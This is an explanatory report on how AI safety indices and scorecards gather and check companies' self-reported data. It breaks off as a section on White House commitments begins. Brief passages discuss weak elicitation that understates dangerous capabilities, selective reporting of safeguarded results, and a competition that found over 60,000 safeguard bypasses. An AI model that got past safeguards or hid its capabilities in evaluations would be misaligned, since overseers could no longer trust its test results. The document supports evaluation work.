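# Verifying self-reported data in AI safety indices and scorecards

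## Where do the figures in AI safety indices come from?

An AI safety index is a published comparison that turns many pieces of evidence about companies or countries into scores, grades or ranks. A scorecard is an index laid out as a table. Each item an index scores is called an indicator, such as whether a developer has a public whistleblowing policy or how its model performs on a safety test. Nonprofits and university groups compile the best-known indices of AI developers. They have no legal power to demand documents, so they rely on desk research, meaning their own search of public material, and on whatever the companies choose to tell them. A self-reported input is information whose only source is the company or government being assessed.

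*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors among the people it is meant to help. It also reports that the first edition, from 2023, contributed to the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the example of a buyer, a law firm that summarises contracts with an AI system and could use the index to work out what to ask its supplier about stored documents. Most other people probably see an index only in a headline that gives a letter grade.

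### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).

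FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and later information does not affect the edition's scores. Most of the evidence is public: system cards (the technical reports that developers publish alongside their models), research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, benchmark scores and press reports. On 20 April the staff also e-mailed the companies a survey on subjects with little public documentation, such as whistleblowing, outside testing before release, and the use of new models inside the company. The survey had 35 questions according to FLI's method section, though the printed form has 34. Companies could skip any of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai sent answers. The other four sent none, including xAI, which had answered for the previous edition.

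Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the companies. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. Reviewers follow no fixed weights within a domain, so one may give more weight to whistleblowing and another to corporate structure. FLI converts the grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale (A is 4.0, F is 0), averages them across reviewers to get a domain score, and averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

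### One answer, from company to grade

Outsiders cannot read Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy, for example. Google's public Code of Conduct describes channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, but the rest of what the Future of Life Institute knows about the policy came from the company survey. In 2026, the first whistleblowing question asked whether the company had a policy and whether the public could read it. Google DeepMind chose "No changes since last year", which skips the remaining whistleblowing questions. The details must therefore come from an earlier survey, most likely the one for the December 2025 edition. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in that edition's survey.

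FLI next rated each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 sub-indicators, which it drew from international standards and its own list of AI-specific concerns. Google DeepMind averaged 5.6, Anthropic 5.7 and OpenAI 5.4. Google DeepMind scored 2 on whether people can easily find the policy. It scored 10 on whether the policy protects employees who go to the media after other channels fail, compared with 5 for OpenAI and 0 for Anthropic. The only evidence FLI lists for Google DeepMind's scores is "Company Survey". Readers can check OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores against their published policies, but nobody outside Google can check Google DeepMind's 10 in the same way.

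Reviewers received the 5.6 along with evidence on three other indicators: company structure, the openness of the whistleblowing policy, and the company's record with employees who have spoken up. They counted some of this evidence against the company, noting retaliation complaints and staff dissent over military contracts. The governance domain received a C-. Averaging it with the other five domains gave Google DeepMind an overall score of 2.01, a C. Since governance is one of six domains, a change of one full letter grade there would move the overall score by about 0.17.

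Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic had come first with a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C. It left out the survey answer, the 5.6 and any disagreement among the reviewers, which are still in FLI's appendices, where few readers look.

### Other indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is narrower, measuring how much developers disclose about their main foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which chatbots and other products run. Wan and colleagues use 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.

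The team gets its information from reports written by the companies and from its own research. For the 2025 edition it contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports that answered all 100 indicators: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team compiled the reports itself from websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent ran a parallel search. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the human team had found on 8. Two team members scored every indicator independently, and each company could then contest or supplement its provisional scores. The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

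Whether a company writes its own report probably affects its score. Companies that did so scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute largely to the effort those companies made. More open companies may also be more willing to take part, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of submitting a report. The 2024 edition gives a better hint of that effect, because companies had to submit reports that year and made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Two developers with identical practices could therefore get different scores because only one submitted a report, and some of the information in that report would have no other public source.

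SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the published documents that set out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The ratings are therefore based almost entirely on what developers have written about themselves. The Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety-frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index, though the institute's own reviewers do the grading. When the two indices agree about a company's framework, their assessments may therefore be based on the same evidence.

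Country indices, such as the Global Index on Responsible AI, rate governments, which may also be the main source of official information about themselves.

### Five kinds of input

Nearly everything that goes into these indices belongs to one of five kinds.

| Kind of input | Example | Self-reported? | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Google DeepMind's answers on whistleblowing | Yes | That the company gave the answer, and often nothing more |
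| Company documents | OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy | Yes | The wording and date, but not whether staff follow it |
| Tests run by the company | Dangerous-capability results in a system card | Yes | The method, if published; the result only with the same model, prompts and code |
| Tests run by others | Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark | No, if the tester publishes the result | The result, by repeating the test on a public model |
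| Figures supplied by governments | A country's spending on AI oversight | Yes, where the index scores that government | The text of a law; administrative figures much less often |

Press investigations and court records fall outside the table. FLI's staff used them to bring out practices that companies had not disclosed.

Indices rely heavily on the third kind. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Readers can seldom repeat these tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can inflate a score because the model has already been trained on some of the questions.

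Tests run by outside groups are the easiest kind to check, but only four of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators are benchmarks that independent groups run on the companies' models. The evidence for other indicators also includes outside testing, but often as described by the company. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside testers, that payment never depends on their conclusions, and that it publishes high-level summaries of the findings and has the final say over what the summaries contain. A reader who sees only such a summary is still relying on a company document. OpenAI lets some testers publish their own findings, but they need its approval to publish work done before release.

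An outside evaluator may also have worked with the companies it evaluates. Gray Swan, the startup behind the tracker that iAfrica describes, compares models on 17 benchmarks. It says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. OpenAI's survey answers list it among the firms that tried to break GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. Readers would want to know about this connection, but it is no reason to dismiss Gray Swan's results, which others can test against the public models.

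### Disclosed, true, or safer

A score can measure any of three things, which the press and the public often confuse. Whistleblowing is a convenient example because the indices assess it in several ways.

The FMTI is designed to measure only whether companies disclose information. One indicator, for example, gives a developer a point for sufficiently disclosing a whistleblower protection policy. According to Exame, the score reflects what a company reveals, not how good its model is.

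The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index mostly relies on company disclosures without checking whether they are true. For a whistleblowing policy, checking would mean confirming that the rules in force inside the company match the ones it has described. The Institute states that it cannot independently verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", and it calls this a significant limitation.

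A company can accurately describe a policy for reporting safety concerns that makes no one safer. For the policy to work, an engineer who sees an alarming test result has to be willing to report it, and someone has to act on the report. Meta scored 4.7 for the quality of its policy, close to the leaders, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about her time there. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Because her case concerned a book and not a dangerous model, it is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat an engineer with a safety concern, but a policy document can't provide evidence of this kind.

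FLI's staff scored a whistleblowing sub-indicator 0 when they found no information on it. DeepSeek's average of 0.0 therefore means that they found no policy, and DeepSeek may still have one. Mistral says it has a formal policy but does not publish it, and it scored 0.5.

### Verification, attestation and audit

Verification is any check of a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. For example, xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit business. A month later it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to public benefit as well as profit. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets, xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 to give up that status, but continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025. Comparing that description with the amended charter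 on file is verification, and takes an afternoon at most.

An attestation is a signed statement, by a person or a device, that a record is authentic or that someone followed a procedure. If Google DeepMind's head of compliance signed a declaration that the survey answers match the policy in force, that would be an attestation. A digital signature from a secure chip recording which model version ran in a test would be another. An attestation makes the signer accountable for the statement or lets others detect later changes to the record. The signature alone does not show that the policy works or that the test was good.

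An independent audit requires much more. A party with no stake in the result systematically examines claims, and the records behind them, against stated criteria. For a whistleblowing system, the auditor might sample case files and check whether each employee got an acknowledgement within seven days, whether the investigator was independent of the department concerned, and whether anyone who reported a problem later lost their job over it. FLI has a sub-indicator for regular third-party audit and certification of this kind, and all nine companies scored 0 on it.

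## What do index makers check before they publish?

The Future of Life Institute trusts companies' official reports. It acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, its staff often cannot tell whether a developer has weak safety practices or good ones it hasn't disclosed.

FLI's staff chose the indicators with this in mind, so the index leaves out some important practices. One is the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Developers rarely publish what they spend on guarding them. FLI looks instead at how a company assesses the cybersecurity risks of its models, but a company could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still store the weights carelessly.

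### What FLI does instead

FLI's staff apply the same search protocol and standards of evidence to every company. They prefer primary sources, so when a newspaper and a company both describe a safety policy, they rely on the company's text if they can. This protects the reviewers from a journalist's misreading but not from a company that misdescribes itself, and it raises the share of the evidence that companies wrote.

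Press investigations supply some of what companies leave out, but they cover companies unevenly. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The lack of reports could mean that the companies behaved well or only that few reporters were looking.

FLI also publishes the companies' survey answers in full, which may be its most useful safeguard because people who know an answer is false can object. An employee who spots a false answer about outside testing can tell a journalist, and a testing firm can dispute how a developer describes their contract. In the Summer 2026 survey, FLI began asking companies to state their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. The answers help reviewers judge how independent a test was, although they are also self-reported.

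The timetable leaves little room for checking. The evidence window closed on 3 June, and FLI sent the grading sheets to its reviewers the same day. The reviewers' job was to judge the evidence in the sheets, and FLI's published method has no stage at which companies can see and contest provisional grades. At least one error reached print. The results table gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C, while the sentence above it gives a C+, both with a score of 2.28. Readers can spot that error on the page, but an error in a company's survey answer is much harder to find.

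### How the FMTI team scores a company

The FMTI team made more checks for its 2025 edition and measured what several of them achieved.

The work began with reports on 13 companies. Seven companies wrote their own and had four weeks to do so, with up to two more on request, partly to give them time to get internal approval to release information. For the other six, the team and an AI agent searched the same public sources in parallel, and a Chinese-speaking team member annotated material that had no English version.

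The agent's results are a useful measure of how much a careful human search overlooks. The agent added an average of 13 indicators per company (range 8 to 17) and missed an average of 8 (range 4 to 16). For Alibaba it added 16 and missed 16, and for each of the other five companies it added more than it missed.

Its advantage depended on the subject. For the use of models after release, where information is scattered across many web pages, it added information on 3 to 14 indicators per company. For training data and computing power, it added information on at most one indicator and missed up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because those details are deep inside a few long documents that someone has to read and understand.

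The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team reviewed everything it retrieved. Even so, the human searchers had missed something on roughly one indicator in eight. This probably affected fewer scores, since an extra detail does not always turn a "no" into a "yes".

This test has two limits. First, the agent ran on Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, one of the six companies under study. Human reviewers would notice if the agent misread Anthropic's documents in the company's favor, but they might not notice if it missed an unflattering one. Second, the team used the agent only for the six companies that had submitted no report. For the others, the scorers worked from reports that the companies had written for the purpose.

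The team then scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with two members independently making each of the 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 89.4%. For each of the 138 disagreements, they went back to the criteria, discussed the case until they reached a consensus, and recorded a justification. One team member, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, which created a conflict of interest. According to Wan and colleagues, the scores were final by then, and another member reviewed his contributions.

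### What agreement between scorers shows

The agreement rate barely changed between 2023 (85.2%) and 2024 (85.3%), when the team used the same 100 indicators. It rose in 2025, after the team rewrote or replaced most of the indicators, partly to define more exactly what earns a point. Clearer definitions could explain the rise at least as well as more careful scoring.

A raw agreement rate also includes some agreement by chance. Before the companies responded, the average score was about 31 out of 100. Two people who each awarded points at random to 31% of the pairs would still agree on about 57% of them, mostly because both would often withhold the point. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that gives (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or about 0.75, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.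 This rough estimate assumes that both scorers awarded points equally often. It suggests that the scoring was fairly consistent, though less so than the 89.4% rate implies.

However, consistency between scorers doesn't show that the report they both read is accurate. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and had caused emissions equivalent to 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The low end implies about 3.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is nearly carbon-free electricity. The high end implies almost 400 grams, about what a gas-fired power station emits. Two scorers can easily agree that the company has disclosed its emissions, but their agreement doesn't narrow the range or test the electricity figure, and they would still agree if the company had misread its meters.

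This weakness is tolerable in an index of disclosure, where a company earns the point by publishing. It matters much more when someone reuses the figure as a fact about the model, or treats a high score as evidence that a company's statements are reliable.

### Who corrects a mistake in the company's favour?

The team then sent all 13 companies, including the six that had submitted no report, their provisional scores and the reasons for them. Companies had one week to send a first reply, and many followed up with long e-mail exchanges and video meetings. On average they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The team made a few of the score changes itself so that it treated companies alike.

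Nearly a quarter of the points in the final average of 40.69 were added after the first round of scoring. The median company updated 21 indicators, about a fifth of the index, so the provisional reports evidently omitted or misread a good deal of information that companies could supply. An index that skips this stage presumably publishes many such errors, which is a reason to be cautious about the grades in the AI Safety Index, especially for the four companies that did not answer the survey.

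A response phase is better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high, though. A company has every reason to report a point it was wrongly denied but no reason to report one it received by mistake, and no other outsider has seen the provisional score.

Suppose a company's disclosures deserve 40 points. The scorers miss eight of those points and wrongly award four others, so the provisional score is 36. The company gets the eight points restored but doesn't mention the four it shouldn't have, so its final score is 44. The score was four points too low and is now four points too high, although the scorers only corrected real mistakes.

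We cannot tell from Wan and colleagues' figures how often companies receive undeserved points. Much of the 9.71-point gain may be deserved, because companies could publish new information during the response phase, and the index rewards publishing it. The team releases the finished reports, so a competitor or researcher can find an undeserved point later, but nobody with a motive to look for one takes part before publication. A simple remedy would be to have a third person challenge a random sample of the points awarded.

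### A government questionnaire from start to finish

Country indices face the same problem on a larger scale, since a government may be the only body that knows what its ministries do. The best-documented checking procedure is that of the Global Cybersecurity Index, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has published since 2015. The index scores countries on their laws, technical bodies, organisation, training and cooperation, and at least one AI index has used its scores as an input.

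For the 2024 edition, ITU asked each government to name a focal point, an official who gathers answers from the relevant agencies. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) reports that 172 countries named one and 152 returned the questionnaire. For the rest, ITU's staff drafted answers from public sources and sent them to each country for comment. If a country didn't comment, ITU scored its own draft.

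The questionnaire for ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* has 83 questions, which officials answer with yes (1 point), partial (0.5) or no (0). ITU chose this format to leave less room for opinion, since an official only has to confirm that a measure exists.

Countries also have to support their answers with evidence. One document, web link, video or photograph is enough for full marks. If a country supplies no evidence and ITU finds none in its own search, the recommended score is 0.

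When an official answers "yes" to a question about a breach notification law, which obliges companies to report stolen data, and uploads the text of the law, ITU's staff check that it is relevant to the question. This is more than FLI can do with most survey answers, and it should stop a government from claiming a law it never passed. For the legal questions, though, ITU measures only whether a law or regulation exists, not how the authorities apply it. A country where no company has ever reported a breach can earn the same point as one with an active regulator. ITU warns readers not to conclude that a country with a high score is more secure.

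ITU's staff then return the checked answers to the focal point, who can amend or approve them. ITU then combines the answers using weights averaged from the recommendations of 140 experts, about 90% of them from governments. The governments being assessed therefore supply the answers, choose the evidence and, through their experts, largely decide how much each question counts.

ITU states in its summary of the *Global Cybersecurity Index* (2024) that each submission "has been independently verified for accuracy". This description is generous. The staff who check the answers are independent in the sense that they work for ITU, not for the government that filled in the form. But they mostly check whether a document selected by that government is relevant to its answer, which is a lower standard than accuracy. ITU is also an organisation of member states, and it helps countries that want to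 raise their scores, for instance by supporting the drafting of national cybersecurity strategies, which the index counts.

Outsiders cannot repeat ITU's check or tell a strong file from a weak one, because ITU keeps the evidence confidential and shares it only with its own team and consultants. It also does not let countries dispute each other's scores. The confidentiality is understandable, since some of the files are internal drafts that a government would not hand over if its rivals could read them.

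By contrast, the National Cyber Security Index, run by an Estonian foundation called the e-Governance Academy, gives a country no points for a measure unless the evidence is public, according to the foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Any reader can follow the links to the evidence, and readers do report broken ones. Real but unpublished measures score zero, so this index probably underrates secretive governments, while ITU's is more likely to overrate governments that are good at filling in forms.

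ITU is now collecting answers for its sixth edition. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection until December 2026, verification until June 2027, and publication for late 2027. Each focal point will have two weeks to approve the checked answers or contest them with new evidence. If the focal point doesn't reply, ITU will use the checked answers.

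The new guidelines call for supporting documents "where possible", whereas the 2024 method required them. ITU may still score unsupported answers as strictly as before. The approval stage is one-sided in the same way as the FMTI's response phase, because only the country concerned sees its provisional answers and it has little reason to point out a mark it doesn't deserve. ITU bars the expert group from seeing or changing any country's responses, which removes one way for governments to interfere with each other's scores. This rule doesn't protect an index maker's own staff from pressure, which helped to end the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking.

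### When one index feeds another

A government's answer to ITU can also feed into other indices. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which scores how well governments can use AI to benefit the public. According to *Data Critique*, an analysis hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, an earlier edition drew on ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and Oxford Insights' own desk research for the part on governance and ethics. The analysis also lists a United Nations survey of online public services and the Global Index on Responsible AI as sources.

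In that edition, an official's "yes" to ITU counted toward a cybersecurity score, which in turn counted toward an AI readiness score. Oxford Insights could not have checked the answer, because ITU does not share the evidence. A reader might also mistake a country's good results in both indices for two independent signs of competence, when the readiness score is partly based on the cybersecurity score.

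Oxford Insights has since rebuilt its index, so the earlier list of inputs may not apply to the 2025 edition. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess 195 countries on 69 indicators, which makes 13,455 scores. They name 15 researchers, each of whom would have had about 900 scores to settle if the team had scored everything by hand. A second independent reading of every score would have doubled the work. Most teams of this size have to rely on data collected by others.

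China rose from 23rd place in 2024 to 8th in 2025, and Iida and colleagues believe it should rank higher still. They blame limited transparency about government initiatives and restricted access to data on where AI is in use. They attribute the rise to a growing body of evidence. Some of the 15-place gain may therefore reflect what researchers outside China managed to learn, and some may reflect the new framework. A reader who sees only the two ranks would probably conclude that the Chinese government had become much better prepared within a year.

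Oxford Insights also has ties to governments. Its chief executive writes in the report that the firm has helped many of them work out how to use AI. This doesn't mean any score is wrong, but a reader would want to know which of the ranked governments have been clients.

### Researchers in place of officials

The Global Index on Responsible AI depends less on what officials choose to submit. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, recruited more than 150 researchers to collect and validate evidence for the second edition, published in 2026. *Invitation to Collaborate*, an appeal for partners in Europe and North America, asked for independent research organisations to lead data collection in one or more countries after about 20 hours of training. That is enough time to learn a scoring guide, but finding out whether a ministry follows its own guidelines takes local knowledge, which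 is presumably why the Center recruits in each region.

Much of what these researchers read still comes from governments, including laws, strategies and guidelines. A published law is an unusual kind of self-report because researchers can confirm from the text that it exists and whether it is binding. According to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, 78% of the responsible-AI frameworks that the index counted in countries of the Global South are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. Anyone with the documents can check a figure like that, but the documents alone don't show whether a ministry's staff apply a framework, even if the ministry says they do. The same distinction applies to the AGILE Index, which compared AI governance in 40 countries in 2025 and also draws on policy documents.

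The Global Index on Responsible AI also looked for information that no government would volunteer. It found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of 135 countries, which a questionnaire to ministries would have been unlikely to reveal. The figure is a minimum, because such evidence tends to come from journalists, courts and campaigners, who can work more freely in some countries than in others. A country outside the 35 may not have misused AI, or its press may be too afraid to report it.

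The first edition was independent of officials but publicly funded. IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for it together with Canada's foreign ministry and the US Agency for International Development, with support from France. The edition covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, so it could hardly avoid rating some of its funders. The lead investigators worked with experts from 15 organisations and with 160 researchers around the world. This makes it harder for a funder to influence a result, since no single office gathers all the evidence. It also makes consistency harder, because two research teams may interpret the same kind of guideline differently. The FMTI's double scoring addresses this problem but requires doing everything twice.

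| Index | Self-reported inputs | Checks made | Checks not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Survey answers from five companies; company documents and test results | Same search rules for every company; use of press reports and outside benchmarks; full publication of survey answers | Comparison of answers with internal records; company review of provisional grades |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Reports by seven companies; public documents of the other six | Two independent scorers; a parallel search by an AI agent for six companies; company response phase | Accuracy of the disclosed figures; an outside challenge to points already awarded |
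| Global Cybersecurity Index | Questionnaires from 152 governments, with evidence they selected | ITU staff check relevance and search public sources; the government approves the result | Whether authorities apply the laws; any challenge from other countries or the public |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Government policy documents; ITU's scores in an earlier edition | Desk research by Oxford Insights | The confidential evidence behind ITU's scores |
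| Global Index on Responsible AI | Laws, strategies and guidelines | Independent researchers collect and validate evidence, including evidence of misuse | Official records that governments do not publish |

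## How accurate have AI developers' own reports proved to be?

Index makers take much of what developers report on trust, so it matters how often outside evidence has contradicted those reports. A mismatch can have several causes. The company's staff may have made an error, such as misreading a test log, or tested under different conditions from an outsider, perhaps by giving the model several attempts at each question. They may have published true results and held back worse ones. Or the company may have published a statement that someone there knew to be untrue. Outsiders can often show that two figures differ without being able to tell why.

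### Capability scores

The most direct comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of new models. It compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own results. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

Epoch ran a one-sample z-test on each model. The test divides the gap between the developer's reported score and Epoch's score by the standard error of Epoch's score, which measures how far that score might be off by chance. A result beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so z is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55.

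| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
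| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the eight reported scores differed significantly from Epoch's, though six were slightly higher. Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores came from the developers themselves and exceed Epoch's by an average of 1.1 points. The standard error of that average is about 1.0 if the errors are independent, so the excess could easily be chance. It could also mean that developers tend to choose settings that suit their own models.

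However, with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap must reach roughly 4 to 6 points to be significant, so a developer that added three points to its true score would probably have passed the test.

GPQA measures capability, and a higher score doesn't make a model safer. Epoch's comparison therefore shows that developers measured and reported a well-known test honestly, which is only indirect evidence about their safety claims. A developer that inflated its GPQA score would also risk embarrassment within days, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. That risk is much lower for results that nobody else can reproduce.

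A larger collection of results looks less reassuring. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had used the same metric on the same model, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of those groups. Such differences appeared in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter, presumably because many of those pairs have no common metric to compare.

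These 94 gaps don't contradict Epoch's findings. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, and some groups may compare two outsiders' scores with each other. Organisations also use different settings, which can change a score substantially. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of Google's language model PaLM. Most models do better when prompted to reason step by step, but PaLM often did worse. Its press release gave readers the wrong idea of how it compared with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which most people now consider better for most purposes. Asterisk adds that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because measuring a model's performance is difficult.

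### Why safety scores are harder to compare

A table like Epoch's for safety would need tests that both the developer and an outsider had run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that developers rarely report results on safety tests. It lists seven leading models against nine benchmarks for safety and responsible use, and most of the 63 entries are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5's developer reported results on more than two of the nine. Only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. By contrast, almost all the developers reported results on the standard capability benchmarks.

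An empty entry is not evidence of a bad result. Stanford HAI points out that developers test their models internally but seldom publish the results in a form that others can compare.

Outsiders have been more active on the common safety benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, which test models on tasks with many steps. Developers mostly skip the shared safety tests and publish scores on their own dangerous-capability tests, which outsiders mostly cannot repeat. The results from outsiders and developers therefore barely overlap, which is probably why nobody has produced a safety version of Epoch's table.

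Even where the tests match, reports may omit the settings an outsider needs to repeat them. At a minimum, these are the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairs for which both a developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Part of this gap may come from how the team's database collects results, since a developer could have stated the settings in a document the database does not draw on.

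Companies that release their models for anyone to download face the same criticism. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the models, but the text often omitted how anyone had tested the model and gave only a general warning that it might produce harmful content, which no outside test could contradict.

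Developers could arrange for outsiders to repeat their tests, but they have promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework at 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers when it decides that a model needs deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible", which leaves its leadership to decide whether outsiders check a result.

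### Do the results support the conclusions?

A developer can report its scores accurately and still draw a conclusion they don't support. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the models' results often looked strong, but the companies usually did not explain why those results showed that a model was safe. The problem was worst for biological and cyber threats.

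OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, describes four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, meaning it would soon be unable to separate good models from better ones. On the other three, the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so still below its high-risk threshold. That conclusion may have been right, but OpenAI did not say what test results would have led it to a different one.

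Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies underestimate what their models can do. Testers need good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. If they do this poorly, a dangerous model can look harmless. A low score takes less work to get, and on a test of help with bioweapons it also makes the developer look better, whereas on GPQA, a science benchmark, a high score does. Stein-Perlman says the companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how large the underestimate is.

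His review is one person's judgement of reports from 2025 and earlier, and a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it has a gap. But his view of the direction of the error has wider support. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most evaluations of AI risk are biased towards underestimating the worst cases. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. A company's own testers would presumably find only a small fraction of these before release, and could honestly report that number.

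The same document contains evidence in the developers' favour. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models. These warnings are more credible than a statement that a model is safe, because a company gains little from exaggerating such a danger in a safety report, although a warning might also make the model seem more impressive.

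Developers can also choose which version of a model to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns against publishing results only for models with safeguards in place. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of dangerous biology questions with its safeguards off and 5% with them on. Publishing only the 5% would be selective disclosure even though the figure is correct, because anyone who gets past the safeguards would have a model that answers 80%.

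*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with that standard and found that developers still disclosed too little in some areas. The comparison measured only how complete the reports were, so a developer could do well with inaccurate figures.

Readers often can't tell whether outside testers were in a position to catch such problems. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Without these details, a report by an expert who had full access for a week can look much the same as one by a contractor who spent an afternoon with the public chatbot.

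### The White House commitments

Companies' promises are harder to check than their test scores. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

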